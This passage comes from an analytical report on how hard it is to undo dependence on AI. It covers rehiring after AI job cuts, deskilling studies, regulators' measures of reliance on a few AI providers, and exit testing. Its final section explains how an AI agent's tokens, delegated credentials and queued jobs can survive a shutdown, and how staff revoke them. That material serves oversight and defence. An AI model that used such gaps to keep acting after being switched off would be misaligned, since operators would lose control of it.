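| Written procedures | Systems change and nobody updates the instructions | Writing and testing new ones, ideally with someone who remembers the old way |
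| Supply of beginners | The employer stops hiring people without experience | The full training time, counted from the first new hire |

These times are rough estimates because jobs differ so much. In colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, one study put the experience a trainee needs at 325 procedures for male patients and 539 for female patients (cited in Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). At ten a week, 539 procedures take about a year. Trainees also need experienced doctors to supervise them, so a hospital that had lost all its experienced staff could not rebuild by hiring beginners alone.

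### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shrank from 3,800 employees to 2,000, mainly by not replacing people who left. According to Gizmodo, Klarna claimed that chatbots were handling two-thirds of its customer-service conversations within a month and doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025, after a pause of about a year, Klarna resumed hiring customer-service agents, according to FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring*. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered.

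Klarna did not go back to its old arrangement. The new agents were freelancers, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company would still not replace other employees who left. In a statement quoted in Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, Klarna called the result a "dual-track approach" and denied that it was a step back from automation.

Klarna also still had "the few thousand human agents" it was paying through outsourcing firms, whom Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually replace, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Adding agents to a service that already has thousands is much easier than building one from nothing, so the case is weak evidence about whether a company that has let all its agents go could rebuild its service.

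The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts much sooner. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that staff disputed this. National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI* reports that their union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

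In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to say it no longer needed the jobs. It told HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that the affected staff could keep their roles, move to other jobs in the bank or leave. The bank reversed the cuts about a month after announcing them, apparently while the staff were still available, so it had little to rebuild. If it had waited a year, many of the 45 would probably have found other work, and the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements.

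Both companies used AI from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since then, so Klarna's complaint about quality is poor evidence on whether a company would want its human agents back today. The two cases are more useful as examples of how much easier it is to reverse course when the people who did the work are still available.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of how common such reversals are. Press reports can't provide one because they favour well-known companies and disputes that a union or chief executive has made public. They are unlikely to cover a firm that quietly refilled twenty posts, or one that tried to rehire its old staff and failed, though the second case would be especially informative.

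Researchers would need to survey firms that had cut jobs because of AI, and ask whether they had refilled the same roles and how long it took. A general business survey would include few such firms. Only 2% of firms in the Census survey reported AI-related job cuts, so a sample of 10,000 would include about 200. If one in ten of those had refilled the roles, only about 20 firms could describe how it went.

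### Whether experienced staff lose their skill

Staff who stay may still get worse at working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Doctors look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a higher detection rate means fewer cancers later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

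*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

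A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the heavier workload may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

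The researchers were surprised that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. Chance could produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months tends to be closer to average in the next three. Chance is less likely to explain the fall across all four centres together.

Pedersen and colleagues came closer to testing a withdrawal by taking the AI software away. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 in each phase. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

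| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The final rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate in either group. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their result differs from the Polish one. Another study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on. If doctors carry that habit into unaided examinations, they may drop it once the software is permanently removed.

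The Norwegian trial can't rule out a moderate loss. Its 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did fewer than 30 examinations after the software was removed. Most of the doctors had used AI for only about 100 examinations.

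Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that experienced doctors couldn't work without this software. But the software only highlights things on a screen, and the doctor still does the whole examination. Someone who hands a complete task to an AI agent gets much less practice, so these results may not apply to that work.

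### Whether learners acquire the skill at all

People who learn a job with AI may never develop the skill that experienced staff risk losing. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for skill loss, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. But most of the experiments are short and measure what people remember or can do soon afterwards.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants GPT-5 for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On three further problems, those who had used it solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The GPT-5 group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

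Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available and excluded people based on those results. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

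In that second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to ask for answers, although the groups had scored about equally at the start.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger effect on software developers. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. The developers with AI didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards. The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, skills people need to check or repair AI-written code.

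Quiz scores varied widely with how the developers used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task averaged 39%, while those who had it generate code and then made sure they understood it averaged 86%. About 26 developers were spread over six patterns of use, so each average comes from only a few people.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether the loss grows with time. Students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on three programming tasks, while those who could only search the web scored 69%. When asked about the tasks immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT students scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT students forgot no faster than the others, so the gap came from learning less. This is a problem if people have to take over from AI, because a refresher course can't restore knowledge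 they never had.

A trial in schools found a similar pattern over a longer period. About a thousand pupils practised mathematics, some with a GPT-4 tutor. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the tutor raised scores by 48% on practice problems but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without AI.

AI can also build skill if people do the task themselves and use the AI for feedback. The same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. The call-centre workers who stayed faster during outages also seem to have learned from their assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompts people to think about when to rely on AI. On a later test without AI, people who had received this feedback did about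 as well as people who had never had AI.

An employer can't infer how well its staff would work without AI from how well they work with it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people consistently did better with AI than they later did without it. Once the AI was removed, people who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, while those who hadn't solved 3.86, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

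Tests that ban AI avoid this problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill. This link was absent among users on the team lists for two major international contests, perhaps because qualifying for a contest that bans AI selects for people who kept practicing while they used it.

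### Missing beginners

If an employer stops hiring beginners, it has no beginners learning the work. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the organisation RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on the first steps of office careers. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

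The estimate depends on that older trend, which would have given 33.4 million white-collar jobs instead of the actual 31.9 million or so. A slightly slower trend would make the gap much smaller. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, a figure that doesn't depend on a trend, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. AI is only one possible cause, and the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

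The 1.5 million missing jobs are not all entry-level, and Irwin and Brown report a smaller change for entry-level jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. If the share in those industries had averaged 20%, for example, an 8% fall would bring it to 18.4%.

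Payroll records give stronger evidence that AI has affected beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate allows for firm-wide shocks, so a general hiring freeze can't easily explain the difference. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports newer data showing that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession.

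An employer that stops hiring beginners may not notice for years that it is becoming less able to work without AI. Suppose a firm has 100 experienced staff, of whom ten leave each year. It hires ten beginners a year, and each needs five years of training. If it stops hiring today, people already in training will keep replacing those who leave, so it will still have 100 experienced staff after five years. Two years later it will have 80. If it then resumes hiring ten beginners a year, the first of them will finish training about five years later, when the firm will have about 30 experienced staff.

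The steady employment of experienced workers in the ADP data is therefore only mildly reassuring, because the first years of such a decline would look the same. A single firm that stopped training beginners could hire experienced people from its competitors, but if the whole profession had stopped, there would be no experienced people to hire. However, many of these beginners may have found work elsewhere that builds similar skills, and AI might make training faster. The payroll data can't show how likely either is.

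### Measuring the human fallback

The most direct measure is how well people do in regular exercises without AI. An employer can pick ordinary cases at random, have staff handle them unaided, and record accuracy and time. It should take the first measurement before introducing the AI, so that it has a baseline for later results. Staff can prepare if they know the date, so surprise exercises better show how a sudden withdrawal would go.

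Small exercises can miss serious losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a success rate from 30% to 25%, an organisation needs about 1,250 cases before and 1,250 after. The Polish study had 795 before and 648 after. A hospital department that tries 50 cases a year without AI would learn whether its staff can still do the work at all, but not whether they have become slightly worse. Hospitals could pool their results for a more precise answer.

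An easier measure is the share of staff who have done the task without AI in the past year. If 10 of 40 claims handlers have processed a claim unaided, the share is 25%, and a manager knows whom to call on first if the AI is withdrawn. But a high share doesn't guarantee good work. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though each was still examining some patients without AI and so would have counted as practised. The measure is therefore most useful as a warning when the share is low.

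Time to rehire should run from the decision to bring people back until the new staff work as well as the old staff did. Ending the measurement at the job advertisement or signed contract, which come much earlier, would make the fallback look faster than it is. An employer can estimate the time from its most recent hires if those people learned to do the task without AI. The estimate will be too low if many employers lose the same model and compete for the same people.

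The number of beginners hired for each experienced person who leaves gives the earliest warning. In the example above, this ratio falls from one to zero in the first year, five years before the number of experienced staff starts to drop. A ratio below one can be harmless if the firm needs fewer people for reasons that would remain after the AI was withdrawn, such as losing customers. If the firm needs fewer people only because the AI does their work, it should judge the ratio against the number of staff it would need after a withdrawal.

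## How financial regulators measure reliance on a few AI providers

An employer can test whether its own staff could manage without AI, but it can't see how many other companies depend on the same model. Financial regulators are better placed to see this because they can collect the same information from every bank and insurer they supervise. They could also build on how they already supervised banks' use of outside companies to store data and process payments. Before banks used language models, regulators expected them to plan for losing an important supplier.

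The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has made the fullest attempt to adapt this method to AI. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it warned that the markets for specialised chips, cloud services and pre-trained models were highly concentrated, so trouble at one key supplier could spread through the financial system. It also said that a lack of data made the danger hard to assess. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) then proposed a list of things to measure.

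### How one supplier can affect many banks

The 2025 report divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and applications. The effects of a failure depend on the layer. If a chip maker stopped deliveries, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and banks would feel the shortage only as demand grew. A cloud failure has immediate effects and can stop several rival models running on the same computers. Withdrawing a model stops every application that calls it, whichever cloud the application runs on, as happened with Fable 5.

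Some companies work in several layers. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud and develops the Gemini models. The Board warns that this integration can raise switching costs, because a bank that wants to stop using a model may also have to move off the cloud that hosts it.

Banks that use AI for different purposes can still be exposed to the same risk. One bank might use a model to detect fraud and another might use one to assess loans, but if the same provider supplies both models and withdraws them, both banks lose access on the same day. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research that makes this point. According to the research, a bank can also be exposed through other businesses. Even a bank that uses no AI could suffer if the companies it lends to relied on a model that was withdrawn.

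### The Board's indicators

The Board's list covers four properties of a supplier's service. Criticality is how much a bank would be harmed if the service failed. Concentration is how much of the sector relies on the same few suppliers, and substitutability is how easily another supplier could take over. Systemic relevance is how far the damage could spread beyond one bank.

| Property | Examples of indicators | Data needed |
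|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Number of critical AI services that outside companies supply | Banks' registers of suppliers, recovery plans and maps of critical operations |
| Concentration | Number of critical services resting on one provider or a closely connected group; market shares in each layer | Registers combined across banks, and information about the suppliers' own suppliers |
| Substitutability | Cost and time to switch; number of competitive providers; relative price and performance | Banks' estimates, public price lists and performance rankings |
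| Systemic relevance | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI; their share of the sector's assets | Registers combined with balance sheets |

The Board reports that authorities collect little of this information. It surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most gathered data on AI use, but they defined AI differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Only a few seemed to be assessing criticality, and they generally relied on banks' own ratings. The authorities' surveys usually left out the AI companies. The Board also found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth.

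That last gap matters most for withdrawal, because substitutability largely determines how much it costs to switch and how long recovery takes. Price lists and rankings are a poor replacement for banks' own measurements. Two models can have the same price and score but need different prompts, as the Pentagon's testers found when they compared rivals to Claude.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board turned from what authorities should measure to what financial firms should do. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft, lists twelve practices. The last covers outside suppliers, including supply chains, concentration and business continuity. The Board calls the list a menu and says it isn't meant to become an international standard, so a bank could ignore the twelfth practice without breaking any Board rule.

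### What British firms report

The UK has some of the best public data. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have run four surveys of AI use, most recently *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. They supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35% in 2024.

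The number of these important systems rose even though they fell from 16% to about 7% of the total, because firms reported so many more systems overall. The share from outside suppliers also rose, from 35% to 53%, so the number of important systems from outside suppliers grew by more than half. This assumes that similar firms answered both surveys.

Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, so the results describe heavy users better than typical firms. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they reported on themselves, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

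Firms also know much less about the AI systems they buy than the ones they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank that doesn't know which model is inside a product can't report it to a regulator, so the official figures may understate how many firms share a model. Wraight reports that 40% of firms rate critical dependence on suppliers as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expect to within one to three years.

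The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, raises the same concern, concluding that advances in AI are connecting financial firms more closely through the technologies and providers they share.

### Calculating concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

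HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's share in per cent. One supplier with the whole market gives an HHI of 10,000, while ten equal suppliers give 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The HHI divided by 10,000 is the probability that two randomly chosen pounds of spending went to the same supplier, so it is a rough guide to how likely two pieces of work are to stop together.

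Suppose five companies sell banks tools for spotting suspicious payments, with market shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The three largest all send the payments to the same AI model, although they look like separate suppliers. The fourth uses a different model that runs on the same cloud as the first model. The fifth runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

| Layer | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
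| Tools | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 2,250 |
| Models | 75%, 15%, 10% | 5,950 |
| Computing | 90%, 10% | 8,200 |

A regulator that looked only at the tools would find a 22.5% chance that two pounds of spending, picked at random, depend on the same supplier. The chance is 59.5% for the model and 82% for the cloud. A bank that bought tools from the two largest companies to spread its risk would lose both if the model they share were withdrawn. If it bought from the largest and fourth-largest instead, it would lose only one tool if either model were withdrawn, but both if the cloud they share failed.

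Real data allow only rough estimates of the HHI. In the latest British survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. That puts the HHI at 2,080 or more, with the minimum assuming that the three have equal shares of about 26.3%. British firms' cloud suppliers are therefore highly concentrated by the American standard. The three most-named model providers had 44% of reported relationships in 2024, up from 18% two years earlier, but the 2024 share implies a minimum HHI of only 645. Both shares are based on the number of relationships, so a small trial counts as much as a system that screens every payment.

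Usage shares from other surveys can't go into the formula, because many firms use more than one provider and the shares add up to more than 100%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, which adds up to 168%. At least 33% of the firms must use both OpenAI and Google, since those two shares alone add up to 133%. Withdrawing either model would be easier if these firms had both ready for the same task. Firms that use one for customer service and the other for writing code depend on both and have no fallback for either.

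### Exit plans and critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm must keep a register of its contracts for digital services. It must also have an exit strategy for every such service that supports a critical or important function, and be able to end the contract without disrupting its business or harming its clients. The firm must document, sufficiently test and periodically review its exit plan. Article 29 requires it to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace before it signs a contract.

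DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. If a designated supplier doesn't deal with a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of its service or end their contracts. A regulator could therefore withdraw a model from European finance without the provider's cooperation, by ordering the provider's customers to stop using it. But regulators can use this power only after a long exchange of recommendations and replies, so it would be of little use in an emergency like the one in June.

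The first EU list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It included no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The authorities must update the list every year.

The British equivalent took longer to start. Its rules for "critical third parties" came into force on 1 January 2025, but the first designations took effect only on 13 July 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). They covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine.

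None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer either. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop models, but designation doesn't automatically bring those models under supervision. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight applies only to the systemic services a company provides to finance. A regulator examining whether Amazon's cloud can recover from a power failure wouldn't necessarily examine what happens if Anthropic withdraws a model that Amazon resells. Adding a developer would also take time, since HM Treasury (2024) expected to need about six months to decide on each recommendation from the regulators.

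Members of Parliament had accused the authorities of being too passive about AI in finance. In a letter of 1 April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, rejected their description of its approach as "wait and see" (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Treasury has since made nine designations, which support the Bank's defence of its approach to cloud computing and financial data, but much less its approach to AI models.

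British oversight is mainly meant to keep a supplier's service running. This helps against accidents, but even a supplier with excellent backups has to stop providing a model when a government orders its withdrawal, so banks need their own exit plans. Designating a supplier as a critical third party doesn't relieve banks of this duty. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), tells them to keep testing their response to disruption and reviewing their exit arrangements.

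### Testing a stressed exit

British banking rules distinguish a planned exit, such as changing supplier when a contract ends, from a stressed exit, in which the supplier fails or the service suddenly stops. A stressed exit is closer to an emergency withdrawal. A bank that uses a hosted model to screen payments for fraud could test one as follows:

1. Managers set the longest interruption that customers and the payment system can tolerate, such as four hours.
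2. Staff trace the tool, the model and the cloud beneath it, and check that the fallback doesn't depend on the same ones.
3. Engineers block access to the model without warning the team that uses it, and start a clock. They can do this on a copy of the system, or on a small share of real payments with extra staff on duty.
4. The team switches to the fallback and runs it at the full normal volume, since a system that copes with 100 payments may fail at 100,000.
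5. Reviewers check the fallback's decisions against cases with known answers. A fallback that works quickly but misses most fraud hasn't restored the service.
6. The bank compares the recovery time with its four-hour limit, fixes whatever caused the delay and runs the test again.

A bank can pass this test and still fail in a real withdrawal, because other banks will need a replacement at the same time. Suppose ten banks each send one million requests a day to provider A, and all ten name provider B as their fallback. B has spare capacity for two million requests a day, so any bank that tests its exit alone will succeed. If A's model is withdrawn, B will be able to handle only two million of the ten million daily requests. If B can add capacity for one million more requests a day each week, the last bank will wait eight weeks.

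No single bank can discover this from its own plan, but a regulator could by adding up the demand in every plan that names B and asking B how much it could serve. In this example, B could cover 20% of that demand. This ratio would be a useful addition to the Board's list, which includes the number of competing providers but not their spare capacity. Banks could also pay B to reserve capacity, as long as B didn't promise the same computers to several of them.

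The shortage might be milder if only the model were withdrawn and the computers running it were still available, because B might be able to rent A's idle chips. How quickly B could do so would depend on who owned the chips and whether B's model ran well on them. A cloud failure would make the computers unavailable too, so the same ten banks could face a worse shortage.

### When concentration helps

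Concentration also makes it easier for a government to stop a dangerous model, an advantage that the HHI doesn't capture. The Fable 5 order went to a single company and took effect worldwide within an evening. If twenty companies had been offering equivalent models, officials would have needed twenty orders, probably in several countries, and the slowest company would have determined the time to withdraw. So concentration tends to shorten the time to withdraw while raising the withdrawal cost. A high HHI is a warning about that cost, but it isn't evidence that the model can't be switched off.

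Whether a government benefits from this depends on where the provider is. In June, US officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption from the restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). British banks bore the risk of a decision that their own regulators could neither make nor reverse. Wraight reports that the trade body techUK argues British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. A choice among American providers would protect British finance from a withdrawal ordered in Washington only if the order covered just one of them.

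The Financial Stability Board notes that relying on too many suppliers can make a bank's systems more complex and harder to manage. Each supplier also has its own contracts, security checks and retirement dates.

A second supplier also helps little if its model has the same fault as the first supplier's. The Board warns that models with similar designs or training data may lead financial firms to behave alike, though it says there is still little evidence of this affecting markets. A bank can check for shared faults by giving both models the same cases. Suppose each gets 5% wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25% of the cases. If both are wrong on 4%, switching from the first to the second corrects a fifth of the first model's mistakes and introduces as many new ones.

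## Revoking the access of AI agents

When a company replaces the model behind an AI agent, or the provider switches that model off, the agent keeps its access to email, databases and payment systems. Someone has to revoke that access separately, often at each service.

### How an agent gets access

Agents mostly access other software with accounts, API keys or tokens. An account may belong to the agent or to an employee whose login the agent uses. An API key is a secret string that usually works until someone deletes or replaces it. Tokens come from OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act in another with a user's permission. The user signs in and approves a set of actions, and an authorisation server issues an access token that typically lasts minutes or hours. The server often adds a refresh token, which lets the agent get new access tokens without asking the user again.

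Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST. Older methods are still common. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) found that 44% of organisations relied on static API keys for their agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), more than half of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. Cutting off an agent that uses an employee's account is awkward because closing the account also locks out the employee.

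### Why stopping the model leaves access open

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an agent's work can continue after a shutdown that appears complete. In their example, an agent makes a reservation with an outside service and queues a job there. An administrator then cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and checks that its program has stopped. The service can still act on the reservation because it accepted the job before the administrator took these steps.

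The last three rows of this table follow Zhu and Wang's comparison of such measures.

| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | New answers from that model | All keys and tokens, and the agent itself if its software switches to another model |
| Stopping the agent's program | That program | Scheduled jobs, tasks on other computers, keys and tokens |
| Cancelling a task | The task, if the service manages to stop it | Sub-tasks, and work that other services have accepted |
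| Revoking a token | Use of that token, where services check for revocation | Tokens derived from it, and jobs accepted earlier |

Zhu and Wang also ran a few tests without real outside services. A scheduled action still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one run that retired the agent's authority centrally. It failed in both runs that also blocked the action at the point where it would take effect. They designed the tests to show this problem, so the results don't indicate how often it occurs in practice.

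### The steps of revocation

Revoking an agent's access starts with finding the agent, which is hard without an up-to-date list of agents and the people responsible for them. Activity logs can't fully replace such a list, because when an agent uses an employee's account, the log may show only the employee's name. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's.

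Staff then have to list everything the agent holds, including scheduled jobs and any access it has passed to other agents. This is easier if someone recorded what the agent was allowed to use before it started work. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only a quarter of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers named this as one of their two main controls. If the agent shares a key with three other programs, deleting the key stops all four, so staff may delay deleting it until the other three have new keys.

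The next step is to cancel the agent's access at each service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the sign-in standards body OpenID Foundation, distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from de-provisioning it, which removes its identity and all its permissions. If staff only revoke the credentials, services may still have the agent registered and trust it. Companies can already use a standard called SCIM to delete an employee's accounts across many services at once, and developers are working on an extension for agents. Staff still have to delete the agent manually from any service that isn't connected to the company's central directory.

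Even then, some tokens keep working, because a service may check a token's signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether it has been revoked. This is fast, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation in such cases extremely hard or even impossible. It suggests tokens that last about five minutes, although renewing them causes delays. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can also remain valid after the agent's task is finished, or expire halfway through.

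The delay grows when one agent has passed its access to another. Suppose each agent in a chain of three can issue a five-minute token to the next without asking the central server. The first agent's token may have five minutes left when staff revoke its access. Just before that token expires, the agent could issue a new one to the second agent, which could do the same for the third, so some access could last almost 15 minutes. One remedy is to make every token an agent issues expire no later than the original. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another, which requires regular proof that the parent agent is still active. When the proofs stop, the agents below it lose their access within a known time.

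Cutting off everything below an agent can go too far, because a shared agent may also be working for someone else. *VERA* (2026) proposes that administrators revoke a single link between two agents. An agent with another valid source of authority would keep working, while an agent with none left would stop, even if it belonged to a different organisation.

Staff also have to search each service for jobs already queued, including scheduled payments, recurring tasks and automatic retries, and block those that depend on the revoked authority. MCP's cancel command doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang recommend reporting the result as "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown", and never counting a missing reply as success. This rule is sensible for any shutdown report, because an administrator under pressure may assume that no reply means the work has stopped.

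Finally, staff reverse what they can. They may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel an order that hasn't shipped, but they can't undo an email that a customer has already read. To reverse an agent's actions, they need to know what it did. Only 49% of the decision-makers in Zorz's report said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### An agent with twelve connections

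Suppose a company decides at 9:00 on Monday to remove an agent that has twelve connections. Access through each connection ends when staff cancel it, plus however long the service goes on accepting an old token. If cᵢ is the time until staff cancel connection i, and rᵢ is the longest an old token can then last, the longest time for which any access survives is

T = max(cᵢ + rᵢ)

| Connections | How the service checks access | Staff cancel it at | Access ends by |
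|---|---|---|---|
| Five office tools | Asks the company's sign-in system at every request | 9:10 | 9:10 |
| Four sales and billing tools | Accepts one-hour tokens without asking | 9:10 | 10:10 |
| Two suppliers' systems | Separate API keys, deleted by hand | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| One customer database | API key shared with three other programs | 11:00 on Tuesday | 11:00 on Tuesday |

Nine of the twelve connections have closed by 10:10 and eleven by 11:00, but T is 26 hours because of the shared key. That delay is realistic. In a survey commissioned by the security company Oasis and reported by Business Wire, 24% of organisations took more than 24 hours to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak.

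If the company switched to five-minute tokens, the four sales and billing tools would close by 9:15, but T would still be 26 hours. The agent would also have to renew those tokens 48 times an hour instead of four. Giving each program its own database key in advance would cut T to two hours.

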